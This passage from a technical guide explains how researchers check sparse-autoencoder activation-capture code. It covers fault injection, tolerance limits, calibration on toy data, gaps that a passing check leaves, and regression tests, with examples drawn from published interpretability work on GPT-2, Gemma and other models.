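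A layer sweep alone would point to the wrong layer here, because without the bias the correlation is 0.99 at the wrong layer and 0.98 at the right one. The encoder check needs no captured vectors, so it reveals the missing bias regardless of which layer the code captures. Once the researcher has repaired the encoder, the sweep gives 0.93 at the wrong layer and 1.00 at the right one.

This is unlikely to happen on many features at once, which is another reason to test several. If two suspected faults remain after the ordered checks, the researcher can test all four combinations of repairs (neither, each one alone, and both) instead of only comparing each repair with the broken code.

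Faults can also combine in the opposite way. In Chen's recomputation, the first successful repair could hide the need for a second. Kim and colleagues describe another combination from their development work, in which two operations that shifted a model's outputs were each correct alone but together exposed one future token to the model.

### Breaking a working pipeline on purpose

Fault injection means adding a known fault to a working system to see whether the tests detect it. Here, the researcher starts with code that passes every check, chooses one fault and writes down which checks it should cause to fail. The researcher then adds the fault and runs every check, then removes it and runs them again to confirm that they all pass.

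*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) follows a similar procedure for faults inside transformers. Its software injects one fault per run, so that any change in the results has a single cause, and reverts the fault afterwards. It also verifies that each fault is present. Without that step, a misspelled setting could leave the code unchanged, and a good check would seem to have missed a fault.

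Three injections cover much of the pipeline:

- Make the capture function return the next layer. The sweep's peak should move one index earlier, because the code now returns entry 8 when asked for entry 7. The token-by-token comparison should fail too. If it passes, the chosen features are too similar in the two layers.
- Remove the start token. The token IDs should fail, and the outlier in the norm plot should move to the first word. If the code centres its vectors, the correlation may stay high.
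- Leave out the encoder bias. In the small SAE from the first section, the activations for the vector (3, 0.5) should change from (2, 0, 0) to (3, 0.5, 0).

An injected fault does not always have a visible effect. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) injects faults into systems that look up documents before answering a question, and notes that later stages may absorb them. A feature comparison can also miss a fault when the feature is inactive. If the feature's pre-activation is −5 and a fault raises it to −2, the activation is still zero. The passages should therefore include tokens with strong, weak and zero activations.

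Kim and colleagues give the closest published example of fault injection in layer-by-layer activation capture. They test whether a language model's vectors depend on later tokens, which they never should. They run two texts that differ only in the last token and record the output of every layer. The outputs at all earlier positions should match exactly, and the first layer where they don't is the likely source of the fault.

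The method was tested on eight kinds of fault, each added at an early, a middle and a late layer of eight public models. It identified the exact layer in all 192 trials. Inspecting the attention masks, the usual check for this problem, detected none of the faults. Weaker faults were harder to locate. In one model, the method never identified the correct layer when a fault had a tenth of its original strength or less, and faults at layer 8 consistently appeared to start at layer 11.

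Injecting faults also exposed the three unresponsive Falcon-H1 models. Their outputs never changed, so they seemed not to depend on later tokens and passed the test perfectly. But the test also missed all 24 faults injected into them. Kim and colleagues now accept a clean result only if the test detects injected faults in the same loaded model.

A feature comparison can also pass without testing anything. The script might filter out every passage, load saved results from an earlier run, or compare the published list with itself. If an injected fault doesn't change the result, one of these may be happening.

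### Testing the tolerances

Introducing faults of different sizes shows how large an error must be before the check fails. For example, the researcher can multiply the local activations by 1.005, 1.02 and 1.1 in turn. With a 1% tolerance, the first should pass and the other two should fail.

Chen similarly checked the test of whether biased examples change the ranking of features. On synthetic rankings, Chen mixed the bias with the true scores in varying proportions. The test first detected the bias at a weight of 0.6, in four of five trials, and detected it in every trial at 0.7 and above. A negative result would therefore be little evidence against weaker biases.

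Tolerances need an upper and a lower limit. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a calculation that adds up what each part of a model writes in a chosen direction and divides the sum by the measured total. The answer should be 1. For OLMo 3 7B it was 3.05 because the calculation skipped a normalisation step, but it passed because the test only required a value of at least 0.90. The revised test requires a value between 0.90 and 1.10, and the corrected calculation gives 0.9999. The tolerance on the regression slope should also have both limits.

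### Calibrating on toy data

Another option is to run the code on artificial data with known answers. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did this before auditing Bloom's layer-8 SAE for GPT-2 small. The audit tests whether an SAE feature that points in the right direction also fires when its concept is present. Bal built a small model with known features, trained SAEs on it, and wrote 37 tests for the audit code. Some of these tests use SAEs so simple that a person can work out the correct result by hand.

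The toy data exposed an error in the experiment. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, each feature should get its own dimension, but in the runs where features were rarest, about 82% appeared to share dimensions. Bal found that those models had not trained long enough, and increasing training from 1,500 to 8,000 steps gave the correct result.

One of the tests also caught a sign error. To measure a feature's effect, the code was supposed to push the model in the feature's direction, but for some features it pushed the opposite way and reported an effect of exactly zero. Bal kept this case as a permanent test.

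Toy data has correct answers that don't depend on a publisher, unlike published activations. But it does not test how the code loads GPT-2, tokenises text or attaches hooks to a real layer, so the comparison with published values is still needed.

### What a pass leaves untested

An exact match can check only one narrow step, as with the scores OpenAI published for its GPT-4-based simulator. OpenAI asked GPT-4 to predict the activations of neurons in GPT-2 XL from written explanations. For each neuron, OpenAI published the true activations, GPT-4's predictions and a score, which is the correlation between them. Chen recalculated the scores from the published activations and predictions, and the results matched to within 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

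The match confirms that OpenAI pooled all the tokens before computing the correlation, rather than averaging a correlation for each passage. But the recalculation didn't involve running GPT-2 XL or GPT-4, so the scores would still have matched if OpenAI had recorded the activations from the wrong layer. The match also doesn't mean that the predictions were good, since the average score was only 0.160.

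A publisher's displayed results can differ from its own data even at this last step. When Chen recalculated the accuracy of Neuronpedia's stored scoring runs from the individual answers, 112 of the 1,001 results differed from the scores on the site.

Comparing feature activations from text to readout tests much more, but it still leaves several parts of a typical project uncovered:

**Layers and models without published SAEs.** If the capture function passes at two layers of GPT-2, it probably works at the others. This is much weaker evidence that it works on a different model, which may have a different tokenizer, block format or layer list. Kim and colleagues' two-text test needs no SAE, so it can still check that the captured rows don't depend on later tokens, but it can't check whether the layer numbers are right.

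When a model generates text, the software usually caches its calculations for earlier tokens and processes only the newest one. A hook then receives the rows for the whole prompt together, followed by one row at a time, and the code that joins these rows may lose or repeat one. The researcher can test for this by running the finished text through the model in a single pass and comparing the vectors. The last generated token will have a vector only in the second run, because generation stops before the model processes it. Small differences between the other vectors are normal. On a model with no fault, Kim and colleagues found a difference of 0.000185 between cached and uncached results, compared with about 10 for the faults they injected.

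Most of Neuronpedia's stored passages contain no more than 128 tokens, so they cannot reveal faults that appear only in longer text. For example, Gemma 2 2B has an attention window of 4,096 tokens, and code that handles this window incorrectly would pass on every stored passage. Kim and colleagues found a similar fault in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, which process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens respectively. The fault appears only after the first chunk, so their original 48-token test would have missed it.

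The comparison covers every token, but a probe may use only one, and correct feature values don't show that the probe reads the right token. Marín compared how seven models process correct and incorrect one-word answers, reading the vector at the last token. For several questions, Qwen2 1.5B's tokenizer split the answer into pieces, so the code read the wrong position. The model showed no preference between right and wrong answers at any layer, which could have been mistaken for a limitation of small models.

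**Errors in shared software.** The fault in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H comes from three lines of code that let later tokens influence earlier ones. The lines are identical in both models' files in version 5.7.0 of the Transformers library. A publisher and a researcher who both ran this code would agree on the wrong values, but a second reference that uses a different library could expose the error. Two machines with the same library may still run different code, because these models use separate GPU routines where available. Kim and colleagues did not test those routines.

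### Records and regression tests

A later failure is much easier to trace if the researcher has kept a record of the last successful run. It should include:

- The exact versions of the model, tokenizer and SAE, preferably with a hash of each file.
- The library versions, operating system, hardware and number format.
- The token IDs, feature numbers and published activations, with the date of download.
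- The capture site, the start-token setting and any chat template.
- The local activations, the measures of agreement and their tolerances.

Names and version numbers may not be enough to identify the code that was used. Neuronpedia scores explanations with a modified copy of another project's code but does not specify the revision, so Chen had to infer it. Chen gives the exact revision for the other two code bases in the study.

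The operating system can change how numbers are rounded. Bal ran the same version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on Windows and Linux, and found 18 matched features on one and 19 on the other. The extra feature was so close to a cutoff that a difference in the last digit decided whether it counted. The same can happen with top-k SAEs, where a tiny change can decide which feature takes the last of the k places. Bal therefore requires identical files only within one fixed environment. Across environments, Bal allows numbers to differ by 0.01% and counts near a cutoff to differ by one.

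Researchers can use two tolerances. The comparison with published values needs the looser limits given earlier, because the publisher's setup is different and partly unknown. A comparison with the researcher's own last successful run can use a limit of about 0.01% if the hardware and number format are unchanged. If a library update shifts every activation by 0.5%, only the second comparison will detect the change.

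These comparisons can form a small regression test, which reruns automatically to catch new faults in working code. Testing five features from each of two layers, with two or three passages per feature, would take little time on GPT-2 small. The test should also include a deliberately injected fault to confirm that it fails when it should. Bal tests the audit's safeguards this way, by changing one count by two or one measurement by 1% and confirming that the safeguards report an error.

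Researchers should run the test after every update to the model, SAE or libraries, and after any change to the capture code. Updates can break unchanged code, as Marín found when hooks in newer versions of Transformers interfered with existing ones. If the test fails, the researcher should find the cause before saving new reference values. If a script replaced the old values automatically, the faulty values would become the reference and the test would pass from then on despite the fault.
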